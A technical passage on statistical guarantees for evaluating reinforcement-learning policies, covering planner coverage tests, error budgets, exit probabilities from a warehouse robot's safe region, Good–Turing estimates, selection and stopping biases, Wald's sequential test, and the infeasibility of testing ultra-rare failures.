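All three planners run their rollouts in a subroutine, which Yin and colleagues call ConfidentRollout and Tian and colleagues call Gather-data. Like MEASURE, both subroutines add one check to the usual rollout loop. Before the policy chooses its next action, the subroutine tests whether the new state lies in the region and stops all rollouts if it doesn't.

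For the warehouse, this check only requires looking up the robot's position on the map. The planners need a more elaborate test because their region consists of the states whose values they can estimate.

**The coverage test.** Every state-action pair has a feature vector φ, a list of d numbers that describes it. The planner estimates an action-value as a weighted sum of these numbers, and fits the weights to the average returns from the core set. The core set's feature vectors form the rows of a matrix Φ, and the test computes the score

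φᵀ(ΦᵀΦ + λI)⁻¹φ,

where λ is a small positive number and I is the identity matrix. A low score means that the core set contains enough similar pairs for the fit to be reliable. Yin and colleagues set the limit at 1.

Suppose there are two features, the core set contains one pair with features (1, 0), and λ = 0.01. The score of a pair with features (x, y) is x²/1.01 + y²/0.01. A pair with features (0.6, 0.05) scores 0.61 and passes. A pair with features (0.6, 0.2) scores 4.36 and fails, because the core set contains almost no information about the second feature. Once the planner adds this pair to the core set, the pair's score falls to 0.81, so it can't fail again.

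The subroutine tests every available action in each state it reaches, not just the policy's choice, because the planner may later switch to another. This takes computing time but no extra simulator calls.

The subroutine stops at the first exit and returns only the new state or pair, discarding the average even if the exit occurs on the last of 14,000 rollouts. This is useful because the planner has to find gaps in its core set, and an exit reveals one. The subroutine also finds bad gaps quickly. If 30% of rollouts exit, the first exit comes after three or four rollouts on average.

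The three versions differ mainly in what they return and what the planner does after an exit.

| Subroutine | Result of a clean batch | After an exit | Policies for which the result holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConfidentRollout | Average return | The planner restarts its rounds of improvement | The policy that ran; the proof adds an imaginary planner |
| MEASURE | Average return | The planner keeps its earlier estimates | Every deterministic policy that agrees inside the region |
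| Gather-data | The rollouts themselves | The planner keeps its earlier rollouts | Every policy that agrees inside the region, including random ones |

The subroutine is useful only if it eventually stops finding new states. It does stop, because each pair that fails the test more than doubles the determinant of ΦᵀΦ + λI when the planner adds it to the core set. If feature vectors have length at most 1, the determinant can grow only about as fast as the d-th power of the number of pairs, so the doubling can't continue forever. With ten features and λ = 0.01, Yin and colleagues' formula limits the core set to 167 pairs, however many states the warehouse has.

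Weisz and colleagues' planner keeps a separate policy for each of H levels of improvement and measures every pair in the core set once per level. If the core set has at most D pairs, there are at most DH successful measurements, so each call gets an equal share of δ, an error probability of δ/(DH). Their formula for D gives 239 in the ten-feature example. With H = 42 and δ = 0.05, each call may fail with a probability of about 0.000005. For all of the roughly ten thousand guarantees to hold together, each call needs 43,518 rollouts, about three times the 14,023 that would be enough if there were only one call.

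A strict count would also include the calls that end in an exit, since each had a small chance of returning a false guarantee instead. There are at most D such calls, so including them raises the total error probability from 0.05 to about 0.051.

### Four equal shares of the error

The proof of Lemma 4.2 divides the permitted error ε (ω in the paper) into four equal parts. For the warehouse, each part is 0.125.

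- The sampling error of the average return may be at most ε/4, by Hoeffding's inequality.
- The rewards that π would earn after the cut-off are worth at most γ^H/(1−γ), which 42 steps keep below ε/4.
- Exits before the horizon can change the value by at most p/(1−γ). This is at most ε/4 if p is at most ε(1−γ)/4, or 0.0125.
- Exits after the horizon can change it by at most γ^H/(1−γ), which is again below ε/4.

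The first two parts bound the difference between the average return and the action-value of π. Evaluators who care only about the tested policy need only these two. The last two parts come from the first-exit argument and bound the difference between π and any π′ that agrees with π inside the region.

The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality twice, once to the returns and once to the exit indicators, with half the error probability each time. Both applications require the same number of rollouts, the 14,023 calculated earlier, because the allowed error is 1.25% of the range in each case (0.125 on a scale from 0 to 10 for the returns, and 0.0125 on a scale from 0 to 1 for the exit indicators).

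As with the zero-failure bound, the error probability applies to the whole call and is not conditional on the batch being clean. A policy that leaves the safe region in one run out of ten could receive a badly wrong guarantee if all 14,023 rollouts were clean, but this will almost certainly never happen.

### Dividing the error unequally

Splitting the error budget equally is convenient in a proof that ignores constant factors, but wasteful in practice. With the exact zero-failure bound, 294 rollouts without an exit are enough to show that p is at most 0.0125, so a quarter of the error budget is far more than necessary for exits.

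The evaluators can instead give most of the error budget to the sampling error, which is the hardest to reduce. With 1,082 clean rollouts, Hoeffding's inequality limits the sampling error to 0.450, and the zero-failure bound limits the effect of early exits to 0.0034 × 10 = 0.034. That leaves 0.016 for the two cut-off terms, which requires rollouts of 68 steps.

| Source of error | 14,023 rollouts of 42 steps | 1,082 rollouts of 68 steps |
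|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 0.125 | 0.450 |
| Rewards after the cut-off | 0.120 | 0.008 |
| Exits before the horizon | 0.125 | 0.034 |
| Exits after the horizon | 0.120 | 0.008 |
| Total | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Simulated steps | 589,000 | 74,000 |

Both plans guarantee, at 95% confidence, that the average return is within 0.5 of the true action-value of every policy that agrees with π inside the aisles. The second needs one-eighth as many simulated steps as the first. Longer rollouts can't reduce the number of rollouts much further, since at least 1,019 would be needed even if the cut-off terms were zero.

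The evaluators can also avoid counting the cut-off twice. The proof compares the average with the value of π, then the value of π with that of π′, so rewards after step H enter both comparisons. But if a run stays inside the region until the horizon, both policies earn the same first H rewards on it, and the estimate misses only what π′ earns later. Comparing the average directly with the value of π′ therefore needs only one cut-off term, and a horizon of 62 steps is enough.

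The Maurer–Pontil bound, which uses the observed spread of the returns, saves more. With a sample standard deviation of 1, about 460 clean rollouts of 68 steps would meet the same target. The exit term would then be about 0.08, a sixth of the budget, because a smaller batch gives a weaker limit on p.

### Keeping the batch when a rollout exits

A planner benefits from stopping at the first exit because it can add the new state to its core set. An evaluator with a fixed region can't use an exit this way, and it can keep the batch.

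Instead, they can calculate a low and a high return for each rollout. If the robot exits at step T, both returns include the rewards before the exit. The low return assumes that the robot earns nothing from then on, while the high return assumes that it earns the maximum reward of 1 at every step, which adds γ^T/(1−γ). If the robot doesn't exit before the cut-off at step H, the low return is the rollout's ordinary return, and the high return adds γ^H/(1−γ) for the steps after the cut-off.

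The action-value of π′ lies between the expected low return and the expected high return, whatever π′ does outside the region. Both returns stay between 0 and 10, so the evaluators can apply the one-sided Hoeffding inequality to each with failure probability δ/2. They subtract the resulting error margin from the average low return and add it to the average high return.

For a clean batch of 68-step rollouts, 762 are enough for an error of at most 0.5 at 95% confidence. The earlier plan needs 1,082 because it allows separately for an unrepresentative average and an unrepresentative exit count, while here one application of the inequality covers both. Evaluators who also want to report a limit on p, and reserve half of δ for it, need 905 rollouts.

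A single exit now barely affects the guarantee on value, although it raises the limit on p by about half. If one of the 762 rollouts leaves the aisles at step 20, its high return exceeds its low return by about 1.2, which widens the gap between the two averages by about 0.0016. The low average alone gives a lower bound on value and needs no allowance for the cut-off.

### Reusing rollouts from an earlier policy

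Tian and colleagues' planner doesn't collect new rollouts after every policy update. Between collections, it reweights the stored returns with importance weights, so it has to keep those weights from growing too large.

The planner does this by changing its policy slowly. Each update multiplies the probability of an action by an exponential factor and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The user chooses a number ρ₀. If the exponents have accumulated to at most ln(1+ρ₀)/(2H) in absolute value since the last collection, no action's probability has grown by more than a factor of (1+ρ₀)^(1/H), so the product of the ratios over a rollout is at most 1+ρ₀. With ρ₀ = 1 and 42 steps, each ratio can be at most about 1.017, and the largest weight is 2, compared with 1,764 in the earlier example with a ratio of 1.2.

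The factor 1+ρ₀ enters the guarantee in two places. A weighted return can be as large as (1+ρ₀)/(1−γ), which widens the range in Hoeffding's inequality. The new policy can also exit up to 1+ρ₀ times as often as the old policy, which produced the rollouts, so the proof requires a limit on the old policy's exit probability that is 1+ρ₀ times smaller. With four equal shares, both effects increase the required number of rollouts by the same factor, (1+ρ₀)². For ρ₀ = 1, the warehouse would need 56,090 rollouts instead of 14,023.

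Reusing a batch saves rollouts only if the batch can serve enough policies. In the single-reward version of the algorithm, with ε = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, a reusable batch needs four times as many rollouts but serves only two policies, so reuse isn't worthwhile. With ε = 0.05, one batch serves eleven policies, and reuse saves nearly two-thirds of the rollouts.

Anyone who implements Gather-data should take the number of rollouts from the proof. The 2024 version of the algorithm sets it to

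n = (1+ρ₀)² ln(8DL/δ)/(2ε²(1−γ)²),

where D limits the size of the core set and L is the number of collection phases. But the proof needs a sampling error of at most ε/4, not ε, and this takes 16 times as many rollouts. If we set ρ₀ = 0 and use the warehouse's logarithm, ln(80), the printed formula gives 877 rollouts. For an error of 0.125 or more, Hoeffding's inequality then limits the probability only to 1.52, which is no limit at all.

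The proof also defines δ′ as the full Hoeffding error probability of one event but later treats it as twice that amount, so the combined error probability is 2δ′, not δ′ as the lemma states. The printed logarithm is large enough to cover this doubling, but not the factor of 16. None of this affects the paper's conclusions about how the number of simulator calls grows, because they ignore constant factors. A later version may correct the formula, and readers can check it against the proof.

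### Exits under a random stopping time

The inequality in step 5 of the first-exit argument is often loose because it treats every exit before the horizon as if it happened immediately. Suppose the robot leaves the aisles in 5% of runs, always at step 20. The bound then allows a change in value of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, plus the cut-off term. But E[γ^T] is only 0.05 × 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.006, so the true change is at most about 0.006 × 10 = 0.06.

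Random stopping measures E[γ^T] directly. If each rollout stops with probability 1−γ after every reward, it is still running at step T with probability γ^T. The probability that a rollout records an exit is therefore the average of γ^T over all runs:

P(the rollout records an exit) = E[γ^T].

This is the quantity in step 4, so the evaluators can apply the zero-failure bound to it without choosing a horizon or adding a cut-off term. After n clean rollouts, they can conclude with confidence 1−δ that the action-values of π and π′ differ by at most 10 × (1−δ^(1/n)).

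The same rollouts can also estimate the value if each rollout's result is its last reward times 10. If all 1,019 rollouts stay in the safe region, Hoeffding's inequality limits the sampling error to 0.464 and the zero-failure bound limits the exit term to 0.036, so their total is at most 0.5. A rollout lasts ten steps on average, so the evaluation takes about 10,200 simulated steps instead of 74,000.

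This large saving arises partly because Hoeffding's inequality doesn't account for the smaller variance of the fixed-length rollouts. With the Maurer–Pontil bound and a standard deviation of 1, the fixed-length plan takes about 31,000 steps, and its advantage grows as the accuracy target becomes stricter.

Randomly stopped rollouts miss most late exits. This doesn't weaken the guarantee on value, because little discounted reward remains after a late exit, but evaluators who need a bound on p itself still have to run every rollout to the horizon.

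### When an exit costs more than the return range

Step 4 of the first-exit argument relies on the assumption that nothing outside the region can reduce the return by more than the return range. For the warehouse, the worst consequence of leaving the aisles is then that the robot earns nothing from that point on. This is reasonable if the robot gets stuck or breaks down, but not if it injures someone.

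Suppose an exit causes a loss of 10,000 in units of return. If the exit probability is at most 0.0034, the expected loss could be as high as 34, more than three times the highest possible return. To bring the exit term back down to 0.034, the evaluators would need to show that p is at most 0.0000034, which takes about 1.08 million clean rollouts. In general, if the loss from an exit is k times the return range, keeping the exit term the same takes about k times as many clean rollouts.

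The effect of this failure depends on whether the reward includes the cost. If it does, the return range is about 10,000 instead of 10, and every bound that used 10 is invalid, including the one on the sampling error. If it doesn't, the guarantee is correct but covers only deliveries, and a reader could easily assume it covers everything that matters. The second case is harder to notice because the arithmetic is correct.

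Discounting can also hide a large cost. If the injury happens at step 40, discounting with γ = 0.9 reduces its cost from 10,000 to about 148. An engineer may have good reasons to discount deliveries made late in the run, but an injury at that point is no less serious. This cost belongs in a separate calculation, where evaluators multiply the undiscounted cost by the limit on p.

The evaluators can sometimes replace the return range with a smaller figure. If both policies reach the outside state S_T, only the difference between their values there matters. If a speed limiter and a fence keep the damage from any exit below 100, whatever the policy does, the exit term is at most 0.34 plus the lost deliveries. But the evaluators need evidence that the fence holds, and clean rollouts can't provide it because none of them came near the fence.

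A second reward function for safety, as in Tian and colleagues' planner, has the same limitation. The first-exit argument applies to it unchanged, and one batch of rollouts gives both estimates. To meet the safety threshold despite estimation errors, the planner aims for a slightly higher one. But the safety reward also lies between 0 and 1 at each step and is discounted, so leaving late lowers the score very little. Suppose the reward is 1 inside the aisles and 0 outside, so that a robot that never leaves scores 10, and the designers require an expected score of at least 9.9. If the robot only ever leaves at the first step after the packing station, and never returns, it can leave in at most 1.1% of runs, compared with two-thirds of runs if it only ever leaves at step 40.

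## Choosing the region, the policy and the stopping point without spoiling the guarantee

Every bound so far assumes that the region, the policy and the number of rollouts are fixed before the first run. The zero-failure bound needs this assumption because it uses (1−p)^n as the probability of n rollouts without a failure. If the evaluators choose any of the three after seeing results, a record without failures can be much more likely than (1−p)^n, or even certain.

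### A region drawn around the data

Suppose the robot delivers each parcel to one of 10,000 equally likely storage bins, and each bin counts as a state. The evaluators run 1,000 rollouts and define the safe region as every state the robot visited. No rollout leaves this region, because the evaluators built it from those rollouts. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.3% on the exit probability. But the region contains at most 1,000 of the 10,000 bins, so a new rollout has at least a 90% chance of ending outside it.

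Smaller adjustments to the region invalidate the bound in the same way. Suppose 1,000 unmapped bays border the aisles, and each rollout enters at most one of them, with probability 0.00001 for each bay. The exit probability is then 1%, and 1,000 rollouts will enter about ten bays. If the evaluators judge those ten bays harmless and add them to the region, none of the recorded rollouts leaves the enlarged region, and the rule of three again gives a bound of 0.3%. The actual exit probability is still 0.99%, because the other 990 bays remain outside the region.

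The simplest fix is to build the region from one batch of rollouts, freeze it, and count exits in a new validation batch. The new rollouts had no influence on the region, so the zero-failure bound applies to them as usual. In the bin example, the chance that even ten validation rollouts all stay inside the region is at most one in ten billion.

This doesn't double the work. Hoeffding's bound on the average return holds whatever region the evaluators draw later, so the first batch can still supply the value estimate. Only the exit count needs new rollouts, and the earlier target of p ≤ 0.0125 takes just 294 clean ones. (The low and high returns from the previous section do depend on the region, so evaluators who use them have to compute them from the new batch.)

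### Estimating exits from states seen once

Sometimes no new rollouts are available, for example because the evaluators have only logs. They can then set aside one rollout, build the region from all the others, and check whether the rollout they set aside leaves it. It does so exactly when it visited a state that no other rollout visited. Repeating this for every rollout gives the Good–Turing estimate:

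estimated exit probability = (rollouts with at least one state that no other rollout visited)/n.

In the bin example, about 905 of the 1,000 rollouts end in a bin that no other rollout reached. The estimate is therefore about 90.5%, which is also the average exit probability of such a region.

The estimate comes from Alan Turing's wartime work on the Enigma cipher, and his colleague I. J. Good later showed that its bias is small. They studied single items, such as words or species, and the probability that the next one would be new. For single items, the estimate is too high by at most 1/n on average, because it applies to a region built from n−1 observations instead of n. A rollout can visit up to H states after the start, so the same argument gives an average excess of at most H/n. With 1,000 rollouts of 68 steps, the estimate errs on the cautious side by up to 6.8 percentage points.

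The estimate's bias is small, but its error can still be too large for a guarantee. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the estimator's worst-case mean squared error for single items is about 0.61/n, which for 1,000 observations means a typical error of 2.5 percentage points. No other estimator can bring the worst case below about 1.6 points. Errors of this size are small enough to detect a region with a 90% exit probability, but too large to confirm that a region's exit probability is 0.3%.

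Confidence intervals are harder to derive than for an ordinary exit count, because whether one rollout contains a unique state depends on all the others. McAllester and Ortiz explain that even after a reduction to independent terms, the terms differ so much in size that Hoeffding's and Bernstein's inequalities can't handle them. McAllester and Schapire, in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators*, derived a high-probability interval for single items. Maurer (2022), in *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces*, gives one that holds much more generally, with an error of at most

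1/n + √(3/(nδ)).

For 1,000 observations and δ = 0.05, the error is 0.246. Reducing it to 0.01 takes about 600,000 observations, whereas 299 clean validation rollouts are enough to bound p by 0.01 at the same confidence. *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025) compares several related intervals by simulation and proposes a way to choose one for a given sample.

The estimate is least reliable when exits are rare. Suppose the robot's rollouts stay in a few common bins, except that on average one in 2,000 ends somewhere new. In 61% of batches of 1,000 rollouts, none do, and the estimate is zero. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that without assumptions about the distribution, no estimator can guarantee a small relative error, even with unlimited data.

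The Good–Turing estimate also needs states that can repeat. A robot's position varies continuously, so two rollouts rarely share exactly the same one, and the estimate would be close to 100% for any policy. Maurer's version counts a point as new only if it lies more than a distance r from all the others. The evaluators can choose r, or the cell size if they use a grid instead, before they look at the data.

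### Using the order of the rollouts

Part of a single batch can sometimes serve as the validation batch. Suppose the evaluators decide in advance to check the last 500 of 1,000 rollouts, and none of those visits a new state. The first 500 then determined the region, and the last 500 tested it without changing it. The zero-failure bound limits the probability of leaving the region to about 3/500, or 0.6%. This bound doesn't apply if the evaluators choose the validation batch with hindsight, by finding the last new state and counting every rollout after it.

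If some late rollouts do add states, the region grows during the test, and its exit probability can only fall. Maurer uses this to bound the exit probability of the final region. If T is the fraction of the last m observations that were new when they arrived, the limit is

2T + 2.87 ln(1/δ)/m.

With ten new arrivals among the last 500, the bound is 5.7% at 95% confidence. Maurer proves the bound for single points, but the proof assumes only that the region never shrinks, so it also applies to whole rollouts.

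Evaluators may also ask about one particular state that no rollout visited. If they named a bay in advance, the upper limit on its probability after 1,000 unvisited rollouts is 0.3%. If they picked the bay because it was empty, they need a correction, but *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) shows that it need not grow with the number of possible states. At most 1/u bays can each have a probability above u, so the chance of missing at least one of those is at most (1−u)^n/u. This gives a limit of 0.78% that holds for every unvisited bay at once, but it does not limit their combined probability. In the earlier example, each unvisited bin has a probability of only 0.01%, and together they receive 90% of deliveries.

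### Finding a small region

A region made of all visited states also tends to be too large. A single rollout that passes through sixty unusual states adds all of them to the region, though the robot may never visit them again. Cohen and colleagues look for the smallest region whose exit probability is at most a chosen ρ.

Checking a given region is easy, but finding the smallest one is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. This holds even if the evaluators know all the transition probabilities and each rollout has only two steps. The proof uses a network in which every point has d neighbours and a walker moves to a random neighbour twice. If k points are all linked to one another, a walker who starts at one of them stays among them with probability ((k−1)/d)². The probability is lower for any k points that are not all linked. A program that found the smallest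 region could therefore find fully linked groups, and finding those is known to be NP-hard.

The paper compares three simple methods with its own algorithm. If the best region for ρ = 1% has 100 states and rollouts have 50 steps, their bounds are as follows.

| Method | Exit probability, at most | Number of states, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every state that a rollout visits with probability 0.0001 or more | 2% | 500,000 |
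| Keep every state visited in about 99,000 rollouts | 2% | About 50,000 on average |
| Keep the likeliest states at each step | 50% | 100 |
| Cohen and colleagues' algorithm, with ε = 0.005 | 3% | 200 on average |

The 50% bound applies when no state can occur at two different steps. For each simple method, the paper gives an example that comes within a constant factor of that method's weak bound.

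A region made up of all visited states has a guarantee here, but only with 99,000 rollouts and only if the evaluators know that a 100-state region exists. In the bin example, any region with a 1% exit probability contains at least 9,900 bins, and the same formula gives a requirement of more than 14 million rollouts.

The authors' algorithm doesn't need to know the size of the best region:

1. Start with a region that contains only the starting state.
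2. Run a rollout and count its states outside the region. If there are h of them and h is at least 1, add them all with probability 1/h. Otherwise, leave the region unchanged.
3. After each addition, estimate the exit probability from fresh rollouts. Stop when the estimate is at most 2ρ + ε.

Step 2 keeps rare rollouts that visit many new states from enlarging the region too much. A rollout with h new states has a 1/h chance of adding all of them, so every rollout that exits adds one state on average, whatever its length.

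The factor of two comes from comparing the growing region with the best one. As long as the growing region's exit probability is above 2ρ, at least half of the rollouts that leave it stay inside the best region, because at most ρ of all rollouts leave the best region. On average, the algorithm therefore adds at least as many states from inside the best region as from outside it. It can add at most 100 from inside, so the expected total is at most 200.

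The algorithm checks its region many times, and each check could be wrong. Fresh rollouts make each check valid, and giving each successive check a smaller share of the total error probability λ makes them valid together. The j-th check gets 3λ/(2π²j²), and these shares add up to at most λ/4, however many checks are run. The number of rollouts needed per check grows slowly. With λ = 0.05 and ε = 0.005, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 111,000 rollouts for the first check and 296,000 for the hundredth.

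In a small experiment, an agent crossed a grid of 900 cells, with a 10% chance of drifting down at each step. The experiment used 2,000 episodes to build regions and 2,000 others to test them. A region of 250 cells contained more than 80% of the test trajectories. With only 60 cells, the greedy method produced a disconnected region that contained none, while the new algorithm's region included a few complete routes. An exit probability of nearly 20% is far too high for a safety claim, so the experiment supports using the method to summarize a policy's typical behavior more than to certify its safety.

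### Choosing the best of several policies

Suppose the engineers train twenty policies, each with an exit probability of exactly 1%, and run 300 rollouts of each. A policy has a 4.9% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of a clean record, for which the zero-failure bound gives a limit just below 1%. For one policy, this is the false-claim rate that the evaluators accepted. But the chance that at least one of the twenty has a clean record is

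1 − (1 − 0.049)²⁰ ≈ 63%.

If the engineers pick that policy and report only its 300 rollouts, they make a false claim at "95% confidence" nearly two times out of three.

The union bound fixes this. Each policy gets an error probability of 0.05/20 = 0.0025, so claiming p ≤ 0.01 requires 597 clean rollouts instead of 299. The evaluators can pick any policy with a clean record, for any reason, and the claim still holds. The correction also works when the policies are nearly identical. The required number of rollouts per policy grows only logarithmically with the number of policies, so 1,000 candidates need 986 clean rollouts each and a million need 1,673.

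The average return needs the same correction. Among twenty policies with equal true values, the highest average is probably an overestimate. A union bound over the twenty policies raises the number of rollouts that Hoeffding's inequality requires from 1,082 to 1,822 per policy.

Choosing one policy and then testing only that one usually takes fewer rollouts than testing every candidate. Testing all twenty policies takes 11,940 rollouts. If the engineers choose a winner from 100 rollouts of each policy and then run 299 new ones of the winner, they need only 2,299. If the winner fails, however, testing the runner-up counts as a second attempt. Evaluators who want the option of testing up to three finalists should give each a third of δ, which takes 408 clean rollouts per finalist.

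### Training data and validation data

A learning algorithm searches through too many policies for evaluators to list and count. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, describe two ways to give a guarantee for a policy found by such a search. They study chance constraints, which limit the probability that a rollout's total cost exceeds a budget. The exit probability is a special case in which any exit exceeds the budget.

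One of their methods improves a policy by trial and error, then tests it on fresh rollouts. With one constraint, the number of test rollouts is

n = 2 ln(2/ζ)/m²,

where ζ is the error probability and m is a safety margin. This is Hoeffding's inequality with an error of m/2. The method accepts the policy if the observed violation rate plus m/2 is at most the permitted probability, and otherwise returns "UNRESOLVED". It also rounds costs up and the budget down, so that a policy which passes the finite test satisfies the original constraint over an infinite horizon.

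In their test problem, a policy moves through eight states, and in each it can take a risky action that has a higher reward but may lead to a bad state. A violation means reaching the bad state within 13 steps, and the permitted probability of a violation is 0.13. Training used 168 million rollouts and produced 250,000 successive policies, from which the method drew one at random. In 602,267 fresh rollouts, that policy's violation rate was 0.12617. Adding the margin of 0.00175 gives 0.12792, which is below 0.13, so the method accepted the policy. Its true violation probability was 0.12601.

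Because of the validation batch, the safety guarantee holds however the training went. It doesn't need the many assumptions about smoothness and bounded errors that Lu and Yi's theorem on the quality of the trained policy requires. A one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit would reach the same margin with a smaller batch of roughly 100,000 rollouts.

The guarantee covers a single validation. A team that retrains after every "UNRESOLVED" and tests again with the same ζ adds another chance of a false acceptance with each attempt.

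Their other method samples each state-action pair separately and builds a set of plausible transition probabilities for each. For any policy, it works backwards from the end of the rollout to calculate the highest violation probability that these sets allow. If every set contains the true probabilities, the result is a valid upper bound for all policies at once, including one chosen after looking at the data. The union bound therefore only has to cover the state-action pairs, not the policies.

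Their simulated power grid has 176 states and 5 actions, which gives 880 state-action pairs and about 10¹²³ policies that assign one fixed action to each state. The experiment considered only 145 policies, so an ordinary union bound would also have loosened the bounds only slightly. With up to 1,000 samples per pair, the method never found a policy it could certify. With 1,500 samples per pair, or 1.3 million in total, it returned a policy in 59 of 60 trials. All 599 policies it returned across the larger sample sizes satisfied the true constraint.

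This approach suits small models. It needs a finite list of states, a known limit on how many states can follow each action, and a planner that can solve the resulting optimization problem. A robot with cameras has none of these, so its evaluators have to rely on validation rollouts.

### Repeating batches until one is clean

Testing one policy twenty times gives as many chances for a lucky pass as testing twenty policies once each. If a robot has a 1% chance of leaving the aisles on each rollout, about one in twenty batches of 300 rollouts will have no exits, so a team that keeps starting over will eventually get one. By then it will have discarded about sixty exits on average, which are the best evidence of the robot's exit probability.

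Extending a batch after an exit also spoils the guarantee, though less obviously. At 95% confidence, the exact upper limit on the exit probability falls to 1% after 299 rollouts with no exit, 473 with one, 628 with two and 773 with three. Suppose the evaluators start with 299 rollouts and extend the batch to the next size whenever it has too many exits to pass. Each test is valid alone, but a robot with an exit probability of 1% passes at one of the four stages about 11% of the time, more than twice the permitted error probability of 5%.

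Evaluators can avoid the problem by fixing the plan in advance, and the plan can allow extensions. The earlier test for p ≤ 0.0125 required 294 clean rollouts, or 444 with at most one exit, each at an error probability of 2.5%. A plan that starts with 294 rollouts and continues to 444 if exactly one of them exits has an error probability of 3.9%. This plan is valid if the evaluators write it down beforehand and reserve the full 3.9% for it.

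Stopping early after a failure needs no correction, because the evaluators then make no claim that could be false. If the plan requires 299 clean rollouts and the fifth one leaves the safe region, they can stop there.

Proofs can contain the same error. In *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2025) question a published safety guarantee that allows the full error probability at each of several stages, so the probability of at least one failure could exceed the intended limit. They suggest dividing the error probability among the stages or using confidence sequences, which stay valid at all times. They also question other proofs that apply an inequality for one fixed function to a function chosen from the data.

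### Watching the results as they arrive

In the 1940s, Abraham Wald developed a test that lets evaluators look at the results after every observation. It compares two exit probabilities, an unacceptable one, p₀, and a lower one, q, that the evaluators hope for. After n rollouts with k exits, they calculate the likelihood ratio

L = (q/p₀)^k × ((1−q)/(1−p₀))^(n−k).

As soon as L reaches 1/δ, they can stop and claim that p is below p₀.

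This is a betting game like those used earlier for the average return, and L is the wealth of a gambler who bets that exits are rare. If p is p₀ or higher, the game is fair or unfavourable to the gambler. The probability that L ever reaches 1/δ is then at most δ, by Ville's inequality, which extends Markov's inequality to the whole course of such a game. The evaluators can therefore check L after every rollout without adding to the error probability.

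With p₀ = 0.01, q = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, each clean rollout multiplies L by 0.999/0.99 ≈ 1.009, and each exit divides it by ten. With no exits, L reaches 20 after 332 rollouts, only 33 more than the fixed plan needs. Each exit adds about 255 rollouts to that total.

In return, the evaluators don't have to guess how many exits to allow. A robot with p = 0.001 has a 74% chance of passing a fixed plan that requires 299 clean rollouts. With the sequential test, it eventually passes, after about 445 rollouts on average. A poor choice of q slows the test but doesn't invalidate it.

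Wald's test also has a lower boundary, at which the evaluators give up. If they stop when L falls to 0.05, two exits within the first 179 rollouts end the test. A robot with p = 0.001 then has at most about a 5% chance of failing the test. Adding this boundary can't increase the chance of a false claim.

### Limits that hold at every moment

Wald's test works for a single target p₀. A confidence sequence gives an upper limit on p after every rollout, and with probability at least 1−δ all of these limits hold at once.

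One way to construct it is to average the gambler's wealth over all values of q between 0 and 1 instead of choosing one. After n clean rollouts, the evaluators can then rule out any exit probability v for which (n+1)(1−v)^n is at most δ. The limit is

1 − (δ/(n+1))^(1/n) ≈ ln((n+1)/δ)/n.

After 1,000 rollouts that all stay in the safe region, with δ = 0.05, the anytime-valid upper bound on the exit probability is 0.99%, compared with 0.30% from the zero-failure bound. It is larger because its logarithm includes an extra factor of n+1, which keeps the guarantee valid whenever the results are checked and whatever target is chosen.

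| Exits | Fixed plan | Wald's test, q = 0.001 | Confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 332 | 984 |
| 1 | 473 | 587 | 1,262 |
| 2 | 628 | 842 | 1,498 |

The table shows how many rollouts each method needs to claim p ≤ 0.01 at 95% confidence. The fixed-plan column is valid only if the evaluators choose one row before they start. With the other two methods, the row can depend on how many exits occur.

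All the limits in a confidence sequence hold simultaneously, so the evaluators may report the lowest one so far, even if a later exit has raised the current limit. Ville's inequality also applies to the earlier betting intervals for the average return.

A fixed plan is usually enough for a simulator that runs thousands of rollouts overnight. Continuous monitoring is more useful when each run is expensive, as with a physical robot, or when the evaluators want to keep collecting evidence for months.

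### What to do after an exit

If one of 1,000 planned rollouts leaves the safe region, the evaluators can finish the batch and report the number of exits with the Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the exit probability, which may still be low enough to meet the safety requirement.

Alternatively, they can enlarge the region and test it again on new rollouts, as the planners in the previous section do when they add a state to their core set. The old rollouts can't count towards the new test, because one of them determined the new region. The evaluators also have to divide δ among the attempts. If they allow up to five regions, each gets δ/5, and claiming p ≤ 0.01 takes 459 clean rollouts. To avoid setting a maximum, they can give attempt j δ/(j(j+1)). These shares add up to δ, and they require 368 clean rollouts for the first region, 477 for the second and 766 for the tenth.

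New rollouts make the exit count valid, but they can't justify enlarging the region. If the region is meant to be free of hazards, someone has to inspect the unmapped bay before adding it to the map. One trip into the bay without an accident is very weak evidence that it is safe.

The engineers may prefer to change the robot so that it no longer enters the bay. That gives them a new policy, which they have to test with new rollouts. They can't include the old policy's 999 clean rollouts, because the change may have created a different way out of the aisles.

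## Obtaining smaller bounds when exits are very rare

Showing with 95% confidence that the exit probability is at most one in a million takes about 3 million rollouts with no exits, and a bound of one in a billion takes about 3 billion. If each rollout covers one minute of driving, a real robot would need 5,700 years to complete 3 billion of them. A simulator that finishes each rollout in a tenth of a second would need nine and a half years on one computer, or three and a half days on a thousand.

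No analysis of the exit count can reduce the number of rollouts needed for a smaller bound without further assumptions. Methods that need fewer rollouts therefore rely on other knowledge, such as how the engineers built the robot or which routes it can take out of the aisles.

### The infeasibility argument

A frequently quoted requirement for passenger aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider this requirement reasonable. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

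In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system that has a one-in-a-billion probability of failing on a ten-hour flight. With one copy on test, the first failure would take 1.14 million years to appear on average. With 10,000 copies it would take 114 years, but test budgets rarely allow more than ten copies. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure probability is no higher than one in a billion would take three times as long, with no failures during the test.

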